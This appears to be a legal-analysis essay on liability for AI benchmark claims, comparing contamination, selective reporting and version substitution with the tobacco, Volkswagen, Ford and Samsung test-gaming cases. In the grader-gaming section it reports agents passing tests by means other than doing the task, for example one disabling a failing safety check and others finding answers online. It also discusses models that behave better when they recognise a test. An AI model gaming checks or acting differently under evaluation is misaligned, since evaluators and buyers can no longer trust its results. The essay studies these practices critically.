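# Legal liability for AI capability and safety claims that rest on gamed benchmarks

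## How benchmark scores are gamed and what the law asks about them

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which AI developers use to compare models. Companies usually publish a table of scores when they release a model, and customers, investors and journalists treat the scores as evidence of what the model can do or how safe it is. Sometimes a score overstates the model's ability. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the company may have tested many versions and published only the best result. The benchmark is then *gamed*, whether or not anyone meant to raise the score.

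People who lose money because they trusted an inflated score can turn to fraud, false advertising, warranty and securities law, all of which covered products that do well on a test and badly in use long before language models were sold. No court appears to have ruled yet on a gamed benchmark from a developer of the largest AI models. One pending case against such a developer concerns advertised usage rather than benchmark scores. According to Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates*, a federal magistrate judge in California trimmed a proposed class action over how much usage Anthropic promised buyers of the top-tier versions of its chatbot Claude, but let the rest go forward because the advertising was "plausibly misleading".

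### From a score to a claim

*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) defines a benchmark as test data combined with a metric, which a community of researchers treats as representing some task or ability. The score itself shows only how one model did on one list of questions. Getting from that score to anything a customer cares about takes two inferences. The first is from the score to an ability: the model repaired 80% of the bugs on the list, so it is good at repairing bugs. The second is from the ability to performance in use: it is good at repairing bugs, so it will repair the ones in our payroll software.

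Either inference can fail without any gaming. Researchers call the soundness of the inference from score to ability *construct validity*, and it is often poor. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition. Slightly under half came with no argument or evidence that they measured it.

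A change in the scoring rule alone can substantially change a model's result. After Meta released two of its Llama 4 models in April 2025, the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave the smaller one, Scout, 36 points on its combined index. Scout's score rose to 43 after the firm began accepting multiple-choice answers in the form "The best answer is A", according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The same article describes a gap between Scout's specification and its performance in use. Meta advertised Scout as able to handle 10 million tokens of text (a token is a word or a piece of one), but on a story-comprehension test by the site Fiction.live, its accuracy at 120,000 tokens was 15.6%, compared with 90.6% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

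Regulators also rely on benchmark scores. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act gives benchmarks a role in judging the accuracy of high-risk systems and in deciding which general-purpose models carry systemic risk.

### How a score rises without the ability

*Contamination* is the presence of a benchmark's questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen without bad intent, because developers train on enormous quantities of public text and code, and many benchmarks and their solutions are posted in the same public places.

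The best-documented example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. A model has to change the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the set, which OpenAI had curated in 2024. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns on each problem, trying to draw out anything they remembered. For certain problems, all three could reproduce the original human fix or the exact wording of the task. Gemini 3 Flash needed only a problem's ID. OpenAI first became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that its staff considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter that the task description did not call for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning mentioned that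 parameter and roughly when it was added to the software.

The audit also found a fault that lowers scores. OpenAI reviewed 138 hard problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six experienced engineers look at each. It found material flaws in 59.4% of the reviewed problems, or about 82, which is 16% of the 500 in the full benchmark. Most often, the tests rejected correct repairs because they required some detail, such as the name of a function, that the task never gave.

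Flawed tests increase the advantage a model gets from contamination. When tests demand an unstated detail, a model that has seen the original fix can pass, while one that hasn't will usually fail. If an uncontaminated model could solve none of the 82 flawed problems, it could not score above about 84%, and a result in the nineties would suggest memorization or lucky guessing. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit. OpenAI concluded that such gains increasingly reflect exposure to the benchmark in training, and it stopped reporting the score. It did not estimate how many points contamination adds, which is the figure a claimant would most want.

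*Selective reporting* means testing many versions or settings and publishing only the best result. The evidence here concerns Chatbot Arena, a public website run by LMArena, which rates models by having visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some developers could privately test unreleased versions on the site without having to publish the results. Meta had 27 such versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this in the paper.

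The best of several scores overestimates ability even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose ten versions have the same ability, and each one's score is that ability plus random noise that follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. Each version has a 93.3% chance of scoring less than 1.5 standard deviations above its true level, so the chance that all ten do is 0.933^10, or 50%. So half the time the best score is more than 1.5 standard deviations too high. The average excess is 1.54 standard deviations for ten versions, 0.56 for two, and about 2.0 for 27.

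Picking the best of several equally good versions raises the score by a modest number of points. If a model has an 82.4% chance of answering each question on a 500-question test correctly, its score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of about 1.7 points. The best of ten such versions will score 85% on average.

Researchers and LMArena disagree about how much this matters on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Two versions that differed received 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. The paper also simulates the gain from private testing but reports it inconsistently, as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation assumes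 an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the ratings of the identical copies lie within each other's margins of error. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes come in.

LMArena has the stronger argument on noise alone. The margins on the identical copies were roughly 21 points either way. If those are 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points, and the best of ten equally good versions would gain about 16 points by chance. A larger gain requires versions that really differ, and then the developer has partly found a better model, which LMArena regards as the purpose of testing. LMArena's objection is much weaker if customers never get the winning version. Outsiders also don't know how much Meta gained, because Singh and colleagues had no access to the final scores of its private versions.

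*Variant substitution* is publishing the score of a version that differs from the one customers receive. The standard example is the Llama 4 release. Meta's launch announcement, reproduced in the programmer Simon Willison's *Llama 4*, credited Maverick, the larger of the two released models, with a rating of 1417 on the LMArena leaderboard. The announcement attributed that rating to "an experimental chat version", which was not the version Meta had put up for download. The Decoder reported that the experimental version ranked second and gave long, heavily formatted answers full of emoticons. The standard version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it a few days later. The drop in rank exaggerates the difference between the two versions, because the gaps between neighbouring models were often tiny. LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental model was customized to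 please human voters, and that Meta's reading of LMArena's policy did not match what LMArena expected of developers.

Around the same time, an unverified anonymous post made a separate accusation. It alleged that Meta's managers had suggested mixing benchmark test sets into the later stages of training, which would be deliberate contamination. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then Meta's head of generative AI, replied that "that's simply not true and we would never do that." In his full statement, which appears in VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality, blames bugs*, he attributed uneven quality to early problems at the services hosting the models. The statement does not address the version on the arena.

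In January 2026 Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* summarises the interview, in which LeCun also said that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A claimant would certainly quote this apparent admission by a senior insider, but a court would want to know how LeCun knew. He did not lead the Llama 4 team, and had said not long before that he had had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the first Llama. He was also leaving after open disagreements with the company.

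*Grader gaming* means satisfying the automatic scorer without doing the task it is meant to check. A model can do this without any action by its developer. In November 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology, published the results of a search through its logs from tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. One task was to send a server into an endless loop by exploiting a particular known vulnerability. OpenAI's GPT-4o instead flooded the server with random data until it stopped responding, and the scorer recorded a success because it checked only the effect on the server. In another task, a safety check in some code was failing when it should not, and OpenAI's o4-mini disabled the check.

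The logs also show agents finding answers on the internet during tests. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, GPT-5 succeeded this way three times and o3 once. CAISI distinguishes this from training data contamination because agents can look up answers even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

These counts are low, though CAISI's search tool may have missed some cases. On SWE-bench Verified, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 tasks with code that satisfied the tests but would clearly fail as a real repair, which added one percentage point to its score. CAISI found no such case among the four other models it checked. The set that included the server attack had only 15 tasks, so one false success can add almost seven points, and several models had at least one. Overall, CAISI considered successful cheating relatively rare on most of its benchmarks and unsuccessful attempts much more common.

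*Test recognition* occurs when a product or model behaves differently because it detects a test. Even if the questions are new and the scorer is sound, the result will still be a poor guide to what the model does for customers.

### Five developers with the same claim

The law treats these situations differently even when the advertisement is the same. For example, five developers might each advertise that their model scores "85% on benchmark X".

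1. In case 1, questions from X were in the training data, and the developer does not know it.
2. In case 2, questions from X were in the training data, and the developer knows it and does not mention it.
3. In case 3, the developer tested many private versions and published the best result.
4. In case 4, the version that scored 85% differs from the version the developer sells.
5. In case 5, X is a safety benchmark, and the model behaves more safely on it because it recognises the test.

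Real events fit these cases only roughly. The Llama 4 arena score is close to case 4, except that Meta labeled the version experimental. A developer that advertises a SWE-bench Verified score today is somewhere between cases 1 and 2. It almost certainly knows that the benchmark has a contamination problem, since OpenAI announced one, but OpenAI tested only three models, so the developer may not know that its own score is too high.

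### What the law asks

A court would first look at the wording of the claim. In the announcement that Willison reproduces, Meta called Maverick "the best multimodal model in its class". Alone, a phrase like that comes close to puffery, which is praise too vague to prove true or false and so not actionable. But a judge can check a specific figure, such as 85% or a rating of 1417. It also matters who made the claim, because a leaderboard may have published the number first. Whether a company is liable for a score it only repeats is a separate question from whether the score was right.

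The next question is whether the claim is false, and here the five cases start to differ. In case 4, an advertisement that says "our model scores 85%" is untrue of the model on sale. In the other four, the developer did obtain 85% with the product it sells, so a claimant has to argue that readers take the number to mean something more, for instance that the model would do about as well on questions it had never seen.

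Most of the doctrines also require the statement to be *material*, meaning likely to affect the decision of the person who hears it. The wording varies with the audience. For investors, the US Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important, and in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) it applied that standard to securities fraud. For consumers, a claim is material under the Federal Trade Commission's 1983 policy statement on deception if it is likely to affect a person's choice or conduct regarding a product, and the Commission presumes that express claims are material. Under the common law of fraud, even a detail that most people would not care about can be material if the seller knows that the buyer cares about it.

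No fixed number of points makes an inflated score material. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a company argued that reports of its cold remedy destroying some users' sense of smell could not matter to investors because they were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court rejected statistical significance as a cut-off and looked at the whole context. By that reasoning, the 2.6 points that selection adds in the example above could be trivial to a buyer whose alternative scores 60% but decisive for one whose alternative scores 84%. Rank can matter more than points. On the arena, two copies of the same model scored 17 points apart through noise alone, and four other models ranked between them.

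Developers can make the more ambitious argument that benchmark scores are not material at all, at least to professionals. Criticism of benchmarks is public, with about 100 publications collected by Eriksson and colleagues, and a large customer will normally try a model on its own work before signing a contract. But developers act as if the scores matter a great deal. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to get a high score on ARC-AGI, a reasoning benchmark, and Meta chose to put its arena rating in the launch announcement. A company that features a score so prominently will struggle to persuade a judge that customers were not meant to care about it. The argument should be stronger against a bank that ran a three-month trial than against a consumer who subscribed after reading the advertisement.

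Fraud also requires scienter (knowing that a statement is false or being reckless about its truth) and reliance (acting on the statement because one believed it). Scienter separates case 1 from case 2. The developer that did not know of the contamination has a good defence to fraud but a much weaker one to breach of warranty, where honest ignorance does not help. A private claimant must normally also show a loss, such as an excessive price, sales that went to a rival, or shares that fell when the truth came out.

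Which of these requirements apply depends on who is suing. A rival that dropped on a leaderboard can sue under the Lanham Act, the federal false advertising statute, but a disappointed customer cannot. The table outlines the position under US law.

| Doctrine | Who can sue | Must the developer have known? |
|---|---|---|
| Common-law fraud | Anyone who relied on the claim and lost by it | Yes, or have been reckless |
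| Lanham Act (false advertising) | Businesses that lost sales or reputation, chiefly competitors | No |
| State consumer protection statutes | Consumers and, usually, the state attorney general | Depends on the state; often no |
| Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission only | No |
| Warranty | The buyer and, in some states, certain others who use the product | No |
| Securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | People who bought or sold the company's securities, and the Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes, or have been reckless |

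## Test results that are accurate and still deceive

Under US advertising law, showing that a model really did score the advertised 85% on benchmark X is only part of a defence. An advertisement is *literally false* if its words are untrue, for example because the model scored 79%. It is *impliedly false* if its words are true but lead people to believe something untrue. Puffery such as "astonishingly smart" is neither, because nobody can check it.

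Literal and implied falsity differ mostly in how they are proved. A judge can find literal falsity by comparing the words with the facts. When the words are true but misleading, the claimant has to show what the audience understood, which in Lanham Act cases usually takes a consumer survey. Still, sellers have lost cases over true but misleading words for at least a century. In *United States v. 95 Barrels of Vinegar* (1924), the Supreme Court ruled against a company that labelled its vinegar as made from selected apples when it had used dried ones.

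### The cigarette that did well in the machine

In 1967 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began rating the tar in American cigarettes using the Cambridge Filter Method. A machine took a two-second puff of 35 millilitres once a minute until the cigarette had burned down to a set length, and laboratory staff weighed the tar and nicotine it collected. Nobody smokes like this, as the FTC said at the time. The ratings were for comparing brands. A person who smoked a 10 mg cigarette and a 5 mg cigarette in the same way would get about twice as much tar from the 10 mg one. The leading manufacturers printed the FTC's figures in their advertisements under a voluntary agreement of 1970.

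Brown & Williamson launched a brand called Barclay in January 1981 with a tar rating of 1 mg, one of the lowest on the market. Gesell (1983), the trial judge in *FTC v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp*, explained that most low-tar cigarettes have small holes near where the tobacco meets the filter that let outside air mix with the smoke before it reaches the mouth. Barclay instead drew the air through four sealed channels that ran along the filter and opened next to the smoker's lips. The test machine left these channels open, but smokers' lips squeezed or covered them, so smokers drew in less air and more smoke.

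Two competitors complained, and the FTC sent the studies from both sides to three outside experts, who put the right figure between 3 and 7 mg. The FTC then withdrew Barclay's rating. Brown & Williamson kept advertising "1 mg tar" and changed only the small print, attributing the figure to "a recognized method used by B & W" instead of the FTC's method.

The FTC sued and won. On appeal, in *Federal Trade Commission v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (1985), Judge Bork upheld the finding that Barclay's claim of 1 mg of tar was "literally true" and yet "inherently deceptive". Buyers can't tell whether 1 mg is a lot without comparing it to other brands' numbers, so they would assume Barclay delivered about as much tar as other 1 mg cigarettes, when it delivered disproportionately more.

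Brown & Williamson had objected that the FTC had no survey showing that smokers read the claim this way. Bork held that the law did not require one. The company itself had said in another lawsuit that consumers relied on the ratings, and cigarette makers had spent heavily on advertising them, presumably because it worked. A disclaimer would not have cured the problem either. An expert had testified that after twelve years of official ratings, smokers looked at the number and skipped the words around it.

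As with a tar rating, few people can say whether an AI benchmark score of 85% is good without knowing what other models scored. A claimant who wants to use Barclay therefore has to show that a model does worse in use than other models with the same score. Showing that it does worse in use than on the test is not enough. If four models all score 85% on a benchmark, but on a new set of equally hard questions three score 75% and the fourth scores 60%, the fourth is in Barclay's position. If all four fall to 75%, the benchmark overstates all four models' ability equally and the comparison between them is sound.

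Developers in case 1, whose training data contained the questions without their knowledge, are likely to argue this. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified extracted memorized material from models made by three companies. Brown & Williamson tried a similar argument. It presented a study in which cigarettes' nicotine ratings differed by a factor of seven but the levels in smokers' blood differed by only 30–40%, and concluded that the rating system was deceptive. Gesell thought that even a 30–40% difference mattered for health, and that nobody had shown a better system to be feasible. So the test's general weakness did not excuse a product that benefited from a weakness in how the test measured that product in particular.

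The appeals court narrowed the order against Brown & Williamson. The trial judge had forbidden the company to advertise any tar figure unless the FTC had approved the figure or the test behind it, and Bork thought this would make the FTC's test the only legitimate one. Under the narrower order, the company could advertise results from a different test if it gave buyers enough information about competing brands to make a fair comparison. Similarly, an AI developer that distrusts a public benchmark can write its own, provided that it also runs its competitors' models on it and publishes those results.

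### A real difference that disappears in use

Barclay's filter was unusual, but the FTC's later cases against cigarette makers rest on a weakness that also affected ordinary low-tar cigarettes. Smokers used to a certain amount of nicotine *compensate* for weaker cigarettes by drawing harder on them or smoking more of them.

American Tobacco's advertisements for its Carlton brand implied that a person would get less tar from smoking ten packs of Carlton than from one pack of certain other brands. The arithmetic was correct on the machine's figures, but the FTC charged in 1995 that the claim was deceptive because smokers who compensate for lower-tar cigarettes would not necessarily get less tar. American Tobacco settled, so no court tested the theory. The settlement order stopped the company from presenting its ratings as a multiple, fraction or ratio of another brand's. The order still allowed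 it to print the two ratings side by side and to call its own the lowest.

AI developers make claims of this form when they turn scores into error rates. On a 500-question benchmark, a model that scores 92% gets 40 questions wrong and one that scores 84% gets 80 wrong, so the leader's developer can truthfully advertise half as many errors. But suppose the leader got 30 of its answers right only because it had seen them in training. Without that help, it would have gotten 70 wrong, one-eighth fewer than its rival. The contamination added six percentage points to the leader's score, which might look unimportant in a table, but it raised the advertised reduction in errors from one-eighth to one-half.

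Philip Morris, which made Marlboro Lights, knew about compensation long before the FTC did. The Department of Justice's 2008 brief in *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* describes the findings of the company's own researchers. In August 1967, the month the FTC announced its testing programme, the company's vice president for research reported that the machine's data "appear to be erroneous and misleading". Smokers took larger puffs on ventilated cigarettes and got about as much smoke as before. By 1974 Philip Morris had a machine that could copy how a particular person smoked. A 1975 report based on it found that smokers of regular Marlboros took in no less smoke when they switched to Marlboro Lights.

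The FTC asked for evidence on compensation in 1983, and Philip Morris did not hand over these studies. As late as 1998 it joined other manufacturers in calling compensation a "hypothesized" phenomenon. The brief supports the smokers who were suing the company, so it is not neutral, but its most damaging passages quote Philip Morris's files.

Those smokers lived in Maine and had sued under the state's consumer protection statute. They said that Philip Morris had used the words "Lights" and "Lowered Tar and Nicotine" on the packet to tell them they would take in less tar than from regular cigarettes, and that it knew this was untrue. Philip Morris replied that the FTC had approved both the test and the words, and that federal law therefore *preempted*, or overrode, the state law behind the claims. In December 2008 the Supreme Court rejected this defence by five votes to four. It did not decide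 whether the packets had deceived anyone, which the smokers still had to prove.

The light cigarette cases help AI claimants where Barclay does not. When contamination affects all current models about equally, comparing them with each other may be fair, but comparing them with last year's models may not be. The older models had less opportunity to see the questions and solutions, which spread across the internet after a benchmark is published. A developer that advertises a 20-point gain over its previous model could be selling something like Marlboro Lights, because the difference on the test is real but much of it could disappear in use. OpenAI gave a similar reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified.

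### Software that recognised the test

Unlike the cigarettes, which couldn't detect whether a machine or a person was smoking them, Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect when they were being tested. Before a new model can go on sale in the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify that it meets the limits on pollutants, including the nitrogen oxides that contribute to smog and asthma. The EPA tested the cars in a laboratory, on rollers. According to the notice of violation it sent Volkswagen in September 2015, the cars' software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running to detect whether a test was under way.

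During a test, the software turned the emission controls up until the car met the legal limit. Afterwards it returned to its normal setting, in which the engine was more powerful and durable but the car emitted more than the limit. The FTC's *Amended Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Equitable Relief* (2017) alleged that the first model, a 2009 Jetta, passed the EPA's test "solely because" of this software. Between late 2008 and late 2015, Volkswagen sold or leased more than 550,000 such cars in the United States under the Volkswagen and Audi names. Porsche distributed another 11,000.

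The FTC's case was about Volkswagen's "clean diesel" advertising. The FTC said the campaign made factual claims that the cars had low emissions, met every state and federal standard and were good for the environment. Some advertisements made such claims outright, with figures such as 90% less nitrogen oxide. Others implied them. In a 2010 Super Bowl commercial, a "Green Police" force arrested people for using plastic bags but waved an Audi diesel through its roadblock. The FTC also had direct evidence, which few claimants get, of what the vague word "clean" was supposed to convey. Volkswagen's marketing plans included a 95% cut in nitrogen oxides as one of the "key messages" behind the word.

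In one online video, two people put white coffee filters over the exhaust pipes of a Volkswagen and an older type of diesel. After ten minutes, the Volkswagen's filter was still white and the other had a black stain. The result may well have been genuine, but coffee filters catch soot and let nitrogen oxide gases through, so the test could not reveal the pollutant that the software was hiding. Safety benchmarks can mislead in the same way if a developer reports a real improvement on a hazard that was never the main concern.

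Volkswagen settled, so no court had to rule after a trial on the FTC's reading of the advertisements. When the FTC announced the first settlement, which covered the cars with smaller engines, it said compensating owners and lessees could cost $10 billion. A related settlement with the Department of Justice and California added $4.7 billion for reducing pollution and promoting zero-emission cars. The FTC told the court in its final report that Volkswagen and Porsche had repaid buyers more than $9.5 billion. Over 86% of those who completed a claim chose to return their car rather than have it modified.

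Volkswagen wrote software to beat a test, whereas Barclay looked better than it was because its test was poorly designed. Neither court in the Barclay case found that Brown & Williamson had built its filter to fool the machine, and the FTC did not have to prove it, because liability under the FTC Act depends on an advertisement's effect on its audience. Intent matters when a buyer sues for fraud. It also affects how useful a score is once the problem is known. Barclay was still an ultra-low-tar cigarette at the corrected figure of 3–7 mg, and a model in case 1 may still be the best available after the contaminated questions are removed. A Volkswagen's laboratory results, by contrast, revealed almost nothing about how it would behave on the road.

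An AI developer can end up in a position close to Volkswagen's without anyone writing code to detect a test. The model in case 5 may have learned to recognise safety tests as a side effect of training. Case 4 is similar in a different way, because a developer that submits a special version to a leaderboard has one version for the test and another for customers, just as a Volkswagen was effectively one car in the laboratory and another for its buyer. The developer may have a respectable reason, such as the cost of running the better version. The law allows for such reasons with cars, letting manufacturers have emission controls shut down in some conditions, for instance to protect the engine, if they disclose and justify this to the EPA. General Motors submitted 90 pages of such disclosures for one model. But disclosure to a regulator is of little use to a buyer who has seen only the advertisement.

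### Whether an official test protects the seller

Philip Morris failed to defend itself with the FTC's test, but Ford succeeded with the EPA's in the Sixth Circuit's *In re Ford Motor Company F-150 and Ranger Truck Fuel Economy* (2023). The claims concerned the fuel economy of two pickup trucks. Ford had measured it on a *dynamometer*, a treadmill for cars. The operator has to set the resistance of the rollers to match the drag that the truck meets on a road, and finds the right setting by letting the truck coast from about 80 miles an hour to about 9 and timing how quickly it slows. Buyers alleged that Ford had reported too little resistance. In their own tests, the F-150 got 20.0 miles per gallon in combined driving, compared with the official figure of 22.

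The Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, dismissed the buyers' claims without deciding whether Ford had gamed the benchmark by tampering with the test conditions. Manufacturers run most of the tests, but the EPA reviews the results and repeats 15–20% of the tests. The agency must then adopt the figure as its own and have it printed on a sticker on every new vehicle. A jury that found Ford's number fraudulent would be overruling the EPA. Congress had also given the EPA powers to investigate and punish false submissions. Federal law therefore preempted the buyers' claims. That included the claim that Ford had deceived them as well as the agency, because any fraud on the buyers was a by-product of fraud on the EPA.

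Ford had gone beyond quoting the sticker, calling the Ranger the "most fuel-efficient gas-powered midsize pickup in America" and the F-150 best in its class. The court allowed these claims too, because they relied only on EPA estimates and added nothing about real-world mileage.

Under this ruling, buyers can sue a company that invents a mileage figure, but may have no state-law claim against one that first gets the same false figure past a regulator. The court expressed no view on what would happen if the EPA itself found fraud. The EPA and the Department of Justice had both closed their investigations of Ford without acting. The Volkswagen case did not raise this problem, because the EPA had itself accused the company and the FTC was suing under a federal statute, which preemption does not affect.

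Philip Morris lost and Ford won mainly because the FTC never required cigarette makers to publish tar ratings, whereas the EPA's mileage rating system is compulsory. As the Department of Justice pointed out, the FTC issued guidance, which does not have the force of law, and let the cigarette companies make a voluntary agreement. The FTC also warns car makers against advertising mileage from any test other than the EPA's.

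A manufacturer loses the protection if it adds claims of its own. General Motors advertised that its diesel pickups cut nitrogen oxides by "a whopping 63%", and buyers alleged that the trucks reduced their emissions controls on the road. In *Andrei Fenner v. General Motors, LLC*, Judge Moore (2024), writing for two of the three judges, held that buyers could not argue that the trucks broke the EPA's standards, because the EPA had certified them. But they could argue that the trucks polluted more than GM's advertisements had led them to expect, even if the EPA had approved every device in the trucks, because GM wrote the advertisements and could change them at any time.

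The court's judges disagree sharply about this. When a majority of the Sixth Circuit declined to rehear *Fenner, et al. v. General Motors, LLC, et al* (2024), the judge who wrote the Ford opinion protested that the buyers had merely relabelled an attack on the EPA's decision. Another dissenter, Judge Kethledge, later had to apply the ruling to GM's Chevrolet Cruze in *Counts v. General Motors LLC* (2025). He read it narrowly, so that a claim survives only if no step in its reasoning challenges the EPA and its evidence exists independently of EPA standards. He sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the buyers could meet that test.

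AI developers are in Philip Morris's position. No US agency appears to prescribe a capability benchmark, adopt the developer's result as its own and require the developer to publish it. A private leaderboard has no legal authority. A developer that accurately quoted a result published by CAISI, the federal testing centre, would have a somewhat better argument, but a published evaluation is closer to the FTC's cigarette guidance than to the mileage sticker. Developers' position would change if Congress set up a licensing system in which an agency certified scores. They would then have a reason to welcome an official benchmark, even a poor one, and to advertise nothing beyond it.

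### "Best coding model", "safe" and the expert reader

On its own, "best coding model" is probably puffery, since "best" could refer to accuracy, speed, price or taste. But courts do not apply the idea very predictably. The FTC treated Volkswagen's "clean diesel" as a factual claim, while in the Cruze case, Kethledge recounts, the trial judge dismissed GM's use of the same phrase as puffery. The judge also refused to let the buyers sue over the statement that the Cruze produced at least 90% less nitrogen oxide and soot than earlier diesels. The buyers did not appeal on either point. A specific number makes a claim easier to attack, but the Cruze ruling shows that it may not be enough to sustain a suit.

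A slogan's meaning can depend on what appears with it. Barclay's advertisements also called the cigarette "99% tar free", and the FTC argued that smokers would take this to mean practically no tar. Gesell found that most people in the FTC's own survey took it as a general claim to be low in tar, and he allowed the slogan so long as "1 mg tar" did not appear with it. By the same logic, "best coding model" conveys very little above a photograph of a programmer, but above a bar chart where the developer's bar is tallest, it means that the model came first on those tests, and anyone can check whether the version on sale did.

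Calling a product "safe" is riskier for the advertiser than reporting an accurate test result. In 1967 the FTC told broadcasters that it would generally not object to accurate tar ratings, but that no cigarette could truthfully be called "safe" or "safer", however low its tar. The machine measured tar, and there was no reliable evidence that a low figure removed the danger of smoking. Similarly, a developer can report that its model refused 98% of the harmful requests on a named benchmark. If it also calls the model safe, it makes a claim about every other kind of request and harm, which the 98% figure does not support.

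Developers can seriously dispute much of this because their customers may understand benchmarks better than smokers understood tar ratings. Bork could assume that the public misunderstood the ratings because an official body had issued them in a single format for twelve years. AI benchmarks are newer, there are hundreds of them, and developers often run them with settings of their own choosing. An engineer who buys models for a bank knows this and has probably read about contamination as well. Such a reader may take "85% on benchmark X" to mean only that the model got that score on that test. Even ordinary buyers can disagree about what a claim means. Moore lists truck owners' interpretations of "clean diesel", which ranged from compliance with federal standards to an exhaust without black smoke. A claimant who says that engineers take a score as a promise about performance on unseen questions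 will probably need a survey of engineers, and the survey might well favour the developer.

This argument could decide case 1, at least for professional customers. It would be less persuasive if the developer had printed its score in a table beside its competitors' scores, because the developer would then have invited the comparison it says no expert would make. It would also be weaker against an ordinary subscriber, who is closer to the smoker than to the engineer.

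The reply does not help in case 4, because even a reader who treats a score as only a score assumes that it belongs to the product on sale. If a different version earned the 85%, the advertisement is literally false, and the claimant needs no survey. Developers can avoid literal falsity by naming the version they tested, as Meta did with Llama 4. The dispute is then about whether readers noticed the disclosure and understood that they would be getting a different version. Barclay's small print failed because it was hard to find and did not tell smokers that the rating was no longer comparable. A disclosure directly beside the score that also gave the result for the version on sale would be much harder to attack.

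## Scores published by others, and the duty to disclose

Brown & Williamson and Volkswagen got into trouble over advertisements they wrote themselves, but AI scores often reach buyers through a leaderboard, reviewer or independent evaluator, and the developer may never mention them. A customer who relied on such a score and wants to accuse the developer of deception has to show either that the score counts as the developer's own statement or that the developer had a duty to disclose how it was produced.

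### The phone that recognised benchmark apps

The closest precedent involves Samsung's Galaxy S4, a smartphone released in 2013. Reviewers compare phones with benchmark apps, which measure processor speed. According to PhoneArena's *Some Samsung Galaxy S4 buyers can claim their share*, the international version of the S4 normally ran its graphics chip at 480 MHz, but ran it at up to 533 MHz, or 11% faster, when it detected apps such as AnTuTu or Quadrant.

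Daniel Norcia bought an S4 in May 2013 after reading online reviews that discussed its benchmark results. He later sued on behalf of other buyers, alleging that Samsung had written code to speed up the main processor and the graphics chip during benchmarks, including in phones with a Qualcomm processor.

In August 2015, Judge James Donato of the Northern District of California dismissed the claims in *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC* that Samsung had misrepresented the phone's speed. He distinguished programming a phone from making statements about it. Samsung had written code, but reviewers at sites such as Engadget and SlashGear had run the apps and published the speed results. Donato cited an earlier decision in Apple's favour, in which the judge observed that if a product's readings counted as statements, a car maker would be guilty of misrepresentation whenever a dashboard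 clock ran fast.

Norcia fell back on *indirect deception*, a theory under which a person who misleads someone is also liable to others who hear the falsehood repeated. Donato doubted that the theory could help unless Samsung had made a false statement for the reviewers to repeat. But he let Norcia try again if Samsung's files revealed such a statement, such as one an employee had made to mislead a reviewer. He also left open whether Samsung could be liable for the reviews on the ground that it had participated in the deception and controlled it.

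The claims about what Samsung had not disclosed survived, except the one under California's False Advertising Law, which requires a statement of some kind. Donato held that Samsung had a duty to disclose the manipulation, if it happened as Norcia alleged, because only Samsung knew about it. Samsung objected that the code was public. The technology site AnandTech had found the manipulation by opening one of the phone's files in a specialist editor and noticing the word "BenchmarkBooster", but Donato did not think an ordinary buyer could have done the same. AnandTech also published its findings more than two months after Norcia bought his phone.

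Norcia later dropped his fraud claim and most of the others, leaving only the claim that Samsung's silence was an "unfair" business practice. The parties then settled. In *Norcia v. Samsung Telecommunications America, LLC* (2021), Donato approved a cash fund of $2.8 million, from which each buyer could claim up to $10. Samsung also promised to get confirmation from its supplier, for three years, that new phones did not contain software that boosted benchmark scores. Press reports put the settlement at $13.4 million because the buyers' lawyers valued this promise at $10.6 million. Donato refused to count that sum because their expert had estimated what Samsung gained from the alleged scheme, not what the promise was worth to buyers.

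Samsung had first tried to move the dispute to private arbitration under a clause deep inside a 101-page booklet in the phone's box. The courts rejected the attempt. A chatbot subscriber who has clicked to accept terms of use would probably find it harder to avoid such a clause.

### Benchmarks with a hidden author

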